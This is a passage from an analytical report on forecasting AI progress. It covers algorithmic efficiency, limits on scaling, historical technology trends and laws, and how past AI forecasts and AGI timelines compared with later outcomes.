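The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs, the standard networks for text before 2017. As compute increased, the transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's, so its advantage grew, reaching about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, they estimate a total saving of 3,360-fold from all the changes they considered. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this saving came from the switch to the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data. For a very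 small model, the total saving is only about 20-fold.

Measured algorithmic progress can continue even when nobody invents anything. If developers keep training the same kind of transformer with more compute every year, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

The experiments were small. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the estimates for 2023 extrapolate the results by about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, which could exaggerate the difference between the two.

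Patel and Han's finding that data mattered most seems to conflict with these results because the two studies compared different things. Patel and Han started with a 2019 transformer and chose the best model size for every test, so their comparison left out both of the big changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified. Plausibly, the transformer brought the largest single gain, and better text then produced much of the progress until reasoning models arrived.

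Much of the gain credited to better methods may appear only as compute grows. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about this, a shortage of compute would slow algorithmic progress too. Forecasts often assume instead that compute and methods are separate causes, so that one can continue if the other slows.

### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by about as much as they would have with a tenfold increase in ordinary training compute, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's review. Companies publish too little about their reinforcement learning compute for outsiders to know how fast it has grown.

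Compute for reinforcement learning probably grew very fast at first because it started from a small share of total training compute. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, and the total grows fivefold a year. If the company raises the share to 50% over two years, compute for reinforcement learning grows 1,250-fold, or about 35-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, and growth falls back towards fivefold a year.

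*METR Time Horizons* predicted on these grounds that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure was 3.6 months, which shows no sign of a return. The share may have had more room to rise than the post assumed, or other improvements may have sustained the pace instead. The argument that a rising share gives only a temporary boost still holds, although the date was a guess. The supply of tasks that a computer can score is another limit.

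Developers can also let a model work longer on each answer, as OpenAI did with o1. The nearest limit is computing capacity. If every answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can produce only a hundredth as many. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026. At that rate, it would take about three years for capacity to grow a hundredfold and offset the increase. A company can use the extra compute on a few valuable problems much sooner, so record-breaking results may improve faster than the AI that most people can afford.

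### One process or several inventions

AlexNet and current language models share a basic method, so the whole period can be seen as a single process of scaling. AlexNet was itself a scaled-up version of LeCun's networks, and Ho and colleagues estimate that scaling produced most of the gains in language models, which supports this view. If this view is correct, progress since 2012 is a fairly good guide to what more compute will bring, but progress will slow when growth in compute slows.

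The other reading is that each stage needed its own invention: the transformer, training on unlabelled text, then reinforcement learning for reasoning. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet, takes a position between the two. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and the years from 2026 as another age of research. The dates are approximate, and reasoning models, arguably the most important invention since the transformer, appeared during his age of scaling. If progress depends on inventions, the past rate is a much weaker guide to the future, because nobody can schedule the next invention.

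Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, doubt that benchmark curves can settle whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget". Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are more helpful because they compare old and new methods using the same amount of compute. By their estimate, an LSTM trained with a typical 2023 compute budget would only match a modern transformer trained with 1/3,360 as much. That smaller amount is about eight times what AlexNet used in 2012, so without the new methods, nearly all the extra compute would have been wasted. But the same methods would have achieved little at small scale, so on this evidence the progress needed both new methods and more compute.

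### Which gains can be repeated

Some of the past gains can happen only once.

| Source of progress | Repeatable? | Nearest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moving training to graphics processors | No | Already done; newer chips still bring gains |
| Better chips | Yes, so far | Pace of chip design |
| Larger budgets | For a few years | Investors' money, then the size of the economy |
| Longer training runs | No | About nine months, around 2027 |
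| Using the stock of web text | No | Exhausted between 2026 and 2032 |
| Filtering text better | Partly | Fixed stock to choose from |
| Correcting the balance of model size and data | No | Already done |
| New designs such as the transformer | Irregularly | Unknown |
| Raising reinforcement learning's share of compute | No | The whole training budget |
| More compute per answer | Partly | Cost |

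One-time gains can produce a steady trend if new ones keep arriving, and so far they have. But there have been only a handful of large gains since 2012, too few to estimate how often to expect another.

By a rough calculation, if budgets for training runs stopped growing, compute would grow only 1.49-fold a year as chips improve. If better methods still added threefold a year, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate, the combined growth would fall from 15-fold to about 4.5-fold a year. That is 55% of the current pace on a logarithmic scale, and METR's doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 6.5. If the gains from methods instead depend entirely on scale, they would slow in proportion to compute, and the doubling time would become about 14.5 months.

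This assumes that compute and methods keep affecting time horizons as they do now, and it leaves out new inventions and any further boost from reinforcement learning. AI would reach a time horizon of one working year about three years after November 2026 at the first of the slower rates and nearly seven years after at the second, instead of about 20 months after.

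## What other technologies show about extending trends

Limits on money, chips or data could slow AI, but people have often predicted the end of a technology trend too early. Many technologies have longer records than AI, so researchers can test how well forecasts based on past trends would have done. Falling costs mostly kept falling at similar rates for a decade or more. Trends in speed, size and other measures of performance were less reliable, and some stopped abruptly.

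### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former head of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers also use the name "Moore's law" for the general claim that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = *B* × exp(−*rt*)

Here *B* is the starting cost, *t* is time in years and *r* is the rate of improvement. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed a different rule for aeroplanes, in which cost depends on *x*, the total number ever made:

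cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

Under Moore's law, cost falls over time regardless of how much people produce, while under Wright's law it falls only as cumulative production grows, perhaps because people learn by making things.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, including chemicals, transistors and beer. They used hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past data and comparing them with what followed. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined time and production fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. The other formulas' forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5 at ten years and nearly three at twenty.

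The two laws did almost equally well because production usually grew exponentially too. Suppose that each year the total number of units ever made grows by 30% and the cost falls by 10%. The cost then falls by 24% each time the total doubles, which happens every 2.6 years. Nobody could tell from these figures whether time or production caused the fall.

The laws make different predictions when annual production stops growing. If factories made the same number of units every year from then on, the total number ever made would take 4.3 years to double and another 8.7 years to double again. Moore's law would still predict a 24% fall in cost every 2.6 years, but Wright's law would predict a 24% fall only each time the total doubled.

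The difference matters for AI because spending on training can't keep growing at its recent rate. Annual production rarely fell much in the data Nagy and colleagues used, so their results are of little use for predicting what happens when growth in effort stops. If better methods for AI improve results mainly at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, AI progress should be closer to what Wright's law predicts.

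### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated how uncertain a forecast of this kind should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means it changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random amount. The random changes accumulate, so if a shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, the forecast for next year starts from the higher price rather than returning to the old trend line.

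To forecast *k* years ahead, they averaged the last *m* yearly changes and assumed that cost would keep changing at that average rate. This can go wrong in two ways. First, *k* years of new surprises will accumulate, which adds *k* to the variance of the error, counting the variance of one year's surprise as 1. Second, the average itself is uncertain, with a variance of 1/*m*. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the average by *k*, which multiplies its variance by *k*². Adding the two gives:

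error variance = *k* + *k*²/*m*

With six yearly changes of data, the forecast variance is 1 + 1/6, or about 1.17, one year ahead and 6 + 36/6, or 12, six years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 3.2 times as large at six years as at one. New surprises contribute more of the variance in forecasts shorter than six years, while uncertainty about the rate contributes more in longer ones.

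The formula assumes that each year's surprise is independent of the last, but in the data, surprises in successive years tended to go in the same direction (autocorrelation). Autocorrelated surprises cancel out less than independent ones, so the range of likely outcomes is wider. Farmer and Lafond could match the actual errors by assuming that 63% of each year's surprise recurs the following year. A price 10% above trend would then rise by about another 6% relative to trend a year later. Without this assumption, the predicted squared errors were about half as large as the real ones.

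The following table shows the effect for a technology whose cost varies as much from year to year as that of solar panels, again using data on six yearly changes. An error factor of 2 means the actual cost is typically half or twice the forecast.

| Years ahead | Error factor, independent surprises | Error factor, 63% recurring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
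| 12 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

The 63% probably reflects more than autocorrelation. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave only 25%, so the higher figure may also compensate for other faults in the model. But with that adjustment, the model predicted how errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, up to 20 years, across more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. The forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead, but at longer range, progress was slightly slower than predicted.

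These results probably make progress look a little too dependable, because Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of their original 66 technologies that had not clearly improved over their whole record. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year. A forecaster in the past would not have known which technologies to leave out.

The researchers also found that longer records gave better forecasts, as they should if a technology's rate of improvement stays the same. But for METR's time horizons, the shorter, more recent record predicted later results better. This suggests that the rate of AI progress has been changing, and if so, the error formula gives too narrow a range for AI.

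### Why some trends stopped

According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the airspeed record rose by about 16 mph a year until 1956 and by about 129 mph a year after that. In July 1976 an SR-71 spy plane reached 2,193 mph, and Air & Space's *The Fastest Jet Flight in History* reports that this was still the record for a piloted jet 40 years later. If the record had kept rising by about 129 mph a year, it would have reached about 8,600 mph by 2026.

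Aircraft stopped getting faster because each type of engine had a limit, and after the last improvement nobody had enough reason to pay for a better one. Faster flight was physically possible, since intercontinental missiles reached about 11,000 mph in the late 1950s.

Airliners have slowed down since the 1960s, mainly to save fuel. According to MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, the Boeing 707 of the 1960s cruised at 525 knots, while airliners in 2009 cruised at 480 to 510. As Slate explains, drag rises roughly with the square of speed, so flying 10% faster increases drag by about 21%. Newer engines are also most efficient at lower speeds. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it had few routes because many countries banned supersonic flight over land due to the noise.

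Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, stopped rising for a physical reason. For decades, engineers could make transistors smaller and faster without making the chip hotter, a pattern known as Dennard scaling. According to the National Academies' calculation, halving every dimension of a transistor lets four times as many fit in the same area. Each stores half as much charge per volt, runs at half the voltage and switches twice as often. Power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so power per unit of area stays the same (4 × ½ × ¼ × 2 = 1).

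This stopped working when transistors became very small. Transistors leak current even when off and need a minimum voltage to switch on, and neither the leakage nor the voltage shrinks in proportion to the transistor. The extra heat has limited practical clock speeds to around 4 gigahertz since 2006, according to lecture slides from the University of Missouri–St. Louis.

Chips kept improving in other ways. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares an Intel processor from 2004 with one from 2014. The newer processor had an only slightly faster clock, but it had about 1.4 billion transistors instead of 125 million and could do much more computing with less power. Intel used some of the extra transistors to put four processing cores on one chip. A forecaster in 2004 would have been roughly right to extend the trend in transistor numbers but badly wrong to extend the trend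 in clock speed.

### Why some trends continued

The number of transistors on a chip kept rising despite decades of predictions that it would stop, partly because companies put far more effort into the problem. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate that doubling that number every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, a team of the original size would now need about 36 years for each doubling.

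A trend can stay steady only because research effort is growing rapidly. Bloom and colleagues found that in many industries, products and firms, research effort rose while progress per researcher fell. This is a good reason not to treat steady AI progress as automatic. If new ideas in AI also get harder to find, keeping up the pace will take ever more research effort, from people or from AI.

Solar power is a clearer success for extending trends. After adjusting for inflation, the price of solar panels per watt fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. From 1980 to 2013, it fell by about 10% a year. A likely reason is that growing production made panels cheaper, as Wright's law predicts, and cheaper panels attracted more buyers, which raised production further. Using data up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as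 in 2013.

Official forecasts of how much solar power people would install were repeatedly too low. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander describes forecasters expecting growth to level off each year, but it continued at the same rate. Simple extrapolation also failed in one case. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar power could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing at its past rate, and it is still nowhere near that. Extending the cost trend worked much better than extending the trend in use, which also depends on the grid, storage and how quickly people replace existing power stations.

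### How often progress jumps

Trends can also break upwards. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 technology trends. It found ten events that each clearly broke from the previous trend and brought more than a century of progress at the old rate. At least one such jump occurred in 12 of the 38 trends.

That share is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for cases likely to contain jumps. It began with about ninety suggestions of possible examples, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. A rival survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. A rough estimate in the discussion of that survey is that perhaps a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would be four out of 50, or 8%. Even in AI Impacts' sample,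 a trend had only about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any one year.

For AI, the causes of discontinuities matter more than their average frequency. Grace (2020) describes the ten events in *Discontinuous progress in history*. In the thousand years or so before nuclear weapons, explosives went from half to twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, because they used a new source of energy and had an enormous budget.

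The jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic had a different cause. Planes had been gaining speed and range for years, but their speed didn't count towards the record until one could fly the whole way. In 1919 a plane made the first non-stop crossing, about four times faster than the best ships. Benchmark scores can jump in the same way. If a task requires several skills, an AI system may fail it completely while each skill gradually improves, and then suddenly succeed.

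How large a technological jump looks can depend on the trend it is compared with. In the 1850s Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it. Compared with an exponential trend in ship size, it was about 400 years early. But the largest British warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and compared with that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola implied that ships would become infinitely large in the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. A hyperbola that fits past AI progress could also fail to predict what comes next.

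AI Impacts' standard for a large jump is hard to apply to AI. METR's time horizon has been growing about tenfold a year, so a jump worth a century of progress at that rate would multiply it by 10^100. An AI system could make a very important advance without coming close to that. AlexNet, which AI Impacts also examined, didn't reach even the lower threshold of ten years of progress.

### Whether every exponential is an S-curve

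Many people object to forecasts of continued AI progress by pointing out that no exponential growth lasts forever. Alexander accepts this, but replies that it doesn't tell us when growth will slow. Besides solar power, he cites the United Nations' forecasts for countries with falling birth rates. The forecasters kept expecting the decline to level off, but it continued.

Commenters on *All exponentials are eventually s curves* disagree about whether expecting an S-curve improves forecasts. One thinks an S-curve should be slightly more accurate because it has the right shape. Another replies that people who use S-curves to predict growth tend to be just as wrong as those who don't. Growth must have a ceiling, but a forecast that puts it in the wrong place can be less accurate than one with no ceiling.

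Alexander thinks the best way to predict a slowdown is to understand what drives the growth. If we know nothing about the causes, he suggests using Lindy's law, which says that a trend will last, on average, about as long again as it has already lasted. The reasoning is that we are probably not observing the trend at an unusual moment, such as the very end of its life. If the present is equally likely to be any moment in the trend's life, then:

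P(at least *r* more years) = *a* / (*a* + *r*)

Here *a* is the number of years the trend has lasted so far. Alexander dates the current period of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it will last at least two more years is then 7/9, or 78%.

But the result depends heavily on when the trend began.

| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance of 2 more years | Chance of 5 more years |
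|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 | 88% | 74% |
| Alexander's starting point, 2019 | 7 | 78% | 58% |
| First reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 50% | 29% |

Lindy's law has no rule for choosing a trend's start date. It is also meant for cases where we know nothing about the causes, and we know quite a lot about the causes of AI progress. Limits on training budgets, for example, are much better evidence about when AI progress will slow down than the age of the trend is. Alexander is right, though, that anyone who predicts an early slowdown should explain what will cause it.

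### Choosing what to compare AI with

A forecast based on other technologies depends largely on which ones are chosen. Technologies with the same purpose can have very different price histories. Farmer and Lafond compared three ways of producing energy. The price of coal fluctuated for 150 years without any long-term trend, nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive, and solar panels became thousands of times cheaper. A forecaster in 1960 who asked how energy technologies usually develop would have learned very little about solar panels.

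Forecasts for AI also depend on which technology it is compared with. If AI follows the pattern of transistors, it should keep improving for decades, but if it follows that of aircraft speed, it could stop improving once further progress costs more than customers will pay. People disagree about which comparison is best, and the historical record isn't enough to settle the question.

Aircraft speed stopped rising partly because passengers cared more about cheap tickets than about saving an hour. Demand for more capable AI seems much less likely to run out soon, because a system that can do more kinds of work has more potential customers. But AI progress depends on rapidly growing inputs, as progress in transistors did, so it seems more likely to slow down as those inputs grow more slowly than to stop because nobody wants more capable AI.

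A deeper difficulty is choosing a unit. Farmer and Lafond needed one that meant the same thing throughout a technology's record. A kilowatt-hour of electricity meets that requirement fairly well, but a television set does not, because newer sets are so much better than old ones. As Lewis argues, AI capability has no such unit.

Their study was also about the cost of making the same thing, not whether a technology would become able to do something new, so it is most relevant to work that AI can already do. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of such work is falling at least fourfold a year.

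The cost of a fixed AI job has fallen by at least 75% a year, faster than the cost of any of the 53 technologies. The fastest of those was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by about 57% a year. Faster-improving technologies were also less predictable. The cost of sequencing was typically more than twice or less than half of what its trend had implied a year earlier. Forecasts of the price of AI work could easily be wrong by as much, and forecasts of what AI will be able to do have even less support from the history of other technologies.

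## How past AI forecasts turned out

Other technologies offer only indirect evidence about AI, but people have made predictions about AI itself since the 1950s. Enough of those predictions can now be checked to compare the accuracy of expert judgement with that of extending a trend.

### Early predictions and surveys

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Programs of that period could solve small problems but mostly failed on larger ones. Disappointed funders cut their support in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, and researchers call these slumps AI winters.

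These failures are a good reason to distrust confident experts, but they are weaker evidence against extending trends, because Simon generalised from a few early programs and had no series of measurements to extend.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 old and new predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. In over a third of them, the predicted date was 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts. If people in every decade expect AI in about twenty years, we can learn very little from their predictions about when it will arrive.

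*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–2013 poll of experts whose median answer gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050. In later surveys of machine-learning researchers, the median date was 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022, according to *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022). It moved to 2047 in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). After a decade of rapid progress, the experts' date was about the same as in the first poll, although the polls covered different groups.

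The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two ideas are very similar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review that language models mostly drafted, reports that asking about the same milestone in a different way can shift the date by 10 to 15 years. Grace and colleagues also warn that experts in AI are not experts in forecasting.

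### Forecasts with a score and a deadline

Recent forecasts are easier to check because they specify a measure and a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament. Its 169 participants included experts in the subject and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. On four AI tests, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. One of these results came in July 2025, when an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

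The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

A group that already expected fast AI progress made much more accurate forecasts. The website AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, mostly through X and its newsletter. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their median forecasts were close on four of five benchmarks. They did worse on some questions about AI's effects. For example, they gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

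The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Todd joined in August 2025 and scored his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026. The table combines results from these sources with a forecast by Cotra.

| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |
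| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% a year early |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | about 2054 | 2026 |
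| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours in November |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 2% | 0.6% |

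Todd gives two reasons for his low benchmark forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

Extending the trend in FrontierMath scores would have worked better, but only from the right starting point. On the curve that Ho and colleagues fit to benchmark scores, steady progress adds a constant amount each year to this quantity:

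ln(score / (1 − score))

The best score was 2% when the AI Digest survey opened and 40.7% a year later, so its log-odds rose from −3.9 to −0.4. The same rise over another year would bring the log-odds to 3.1, or a score of 96%, which is very close to what happened. But OpenAI's o3 raised the best score to 24% soon after the survey opened. Someone who measured the year's progress from there would have forecast only 60% for the end of 2026.

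### The surprise in mathematics

Almost nobody expected AI to solve famous open problems so soon. The researchers' median forecast of 2054 was 28 years too late. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP's first paper, reports that its experts were less far off, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

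November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis satisfies LEAP's question about substantial help, but not *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus question requires an AI system to work independently and a mathematics journal to publish the proof. The median prediction of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof does not qualify because Alpöge helped to steer it.

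Extending trends would not have helped much here, because there were no earlier AI solutions to Millennium problems to extrapolate from. Forecasters had to judge how much they could infer from FrontierMath scores about AI's ability to find new proofs. Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. That was a reasonable guess in 2025, but it was wrong, at least for mathematics.

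### Forecasts of time horizons

When Cotra made her forecast in January 2026, the longest 50% horizon that METR had measured was about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She forecast 24 hours, in case the faster recent trend continued, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. It solved, at least some of the time, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. By early March, Cotra considered her forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

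She probably overcorrected. From 40 hours in November, a doubling time of 3.6 months would bring the horizon to a little over 50 hours by the end of December. Extending the recent trend would have come closer than either of her forecasts. METR's January revision, published two weeks after her first forecast, gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, which would raise a five-hour horizon to about 35 hours in a year. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

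Cotra also doubts that the trend will mean the same thing for much longer tasks. Few tasks seem to need a year of one person's continuous work. A year-long software project is mostly a collection of smaller jobs, just as a test of a hundred sums is a hundred very short tasks. If so, AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour jobs might complete projects of any size by splitting up the work, and the measured horizon could rise suddenly. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting up a six-month project well might take two months.

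LEAP's panel was more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the public by 2037. The longest 80% horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Even at the old doubling time of seven months, it would reach eight hours in about 17 months, or September 2027, so the experts were predicting a marked slowdown. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours, nearly the level the experts expected at the end of the year.

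### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. Many readers considered it absurdly fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with events on each measure. They estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and raised this to about 75% in July after more data came in.

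The accuracy of AI 2027's forecasts varied a lot between measures. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. AI also sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the scenario's estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025 was too high.

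If the pace stayed at 65%, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would happen between about August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo don't expect a constant pace, because they think growth in computing power and research staff will slow. With that adjustment, they estimated in February that the events would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

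Progress 25–35% slower than predicted is a fairly small error for a scenario this extreme, and much smaller than the 28-year error in the researchers' survey. But the grades cover only the scenario's early, less dramatic part, not its central prediction that AI will greatly accelerate its own development.

### Which forecasters did best

Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the least accurate forecasters of AI progress. He ranks AI experts above them but thinks they also underestimated its pace. He thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

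The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher because it gives no credit to predictions that come true late. Of five prominent predictions that had come due by September, only the one about an olympiad gold medal came true on time. The failures included predictions by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code in 2025 and by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site doesn't name its scorers, and it picks the most publicized claims, which are probably more extreme than a typical forecast. Still, company leaders raise money on these promises, so some optimism is to be expected.

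Superforecasters' habit of assuming little change may have made their AI forecasts less accurate. The habit normally works because most things they forecast change slowly. They seem to have learned from their mistakes, since their spring 2026 dates were slightly earlier than the experts'.

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. This isn't strong evidence about AI specifically, because the tournament also covered climate, weapons and disease, and the Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow changes.

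The AI forecasts support extending trends more directly. Some people who underestimated Cybench scores said the tasks had seemed hard, but they hadn't looked at how fast earlier scores had risen. Over one or two years, a forecaster who simply extended the recent trend would have beaten most experts.

### Reasons to discount the record

The choice of questions makes forecasters look more pessimistic about AI progress than they are. Researchers usually ask about new benchmarks on which scores are low and can hardly fall, and companies often train their models to do well on these benchmarks. Open Philanthropy found that people in an older Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

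Forecasts of small economic effects have held up. Most LEAP forecasters expected little change in economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been little. Revenue is the main exception. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may be too high. Rapid sales growth shows that customers want the product, but AI companies can still be a small part of the economy.

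Several of the scorers were assessing their own views or predictions. Todd had publicly argued for short timelines, and Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write the scenario they graded. Both reviews include admissions of error, which is reassuring, but the scorers still had to make choices that affected the result. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have put progress at 75% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, not 65%. On one measure, the 80% time horizon, progress was at 104% of the pace in the authors' model but only 66% of the pace on their published graph, because the graph contained an error.

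The scored forecasts cover a short period and are not independent. Reasoning models improved scores in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity at about the same time. A forecaster who did not foresee them would have guessed too low in all three fields, so ten missed forecasts may reflect little more than one mistake. Extending past trends has predicted progress well since 2024, but that record has the same weakness because it comes mostly from a single period of rapid growth.

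Forecasters who are accurate over a year or two may not be accurate over longer periods. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about existential risk than the others. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

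### Expert dates in late 2026

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasters define AGI differently and predict different dates for it.

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", able to do the mental tasks people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |
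| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program | Median of mid-2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | In two to three years |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Median of 2047 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Same | Median of 2050 |

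Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports Legg's estimate. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his date more than a year earlier, mainly because programming agents had improved faster than he expected. His group revised its forecasts again in November. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity.

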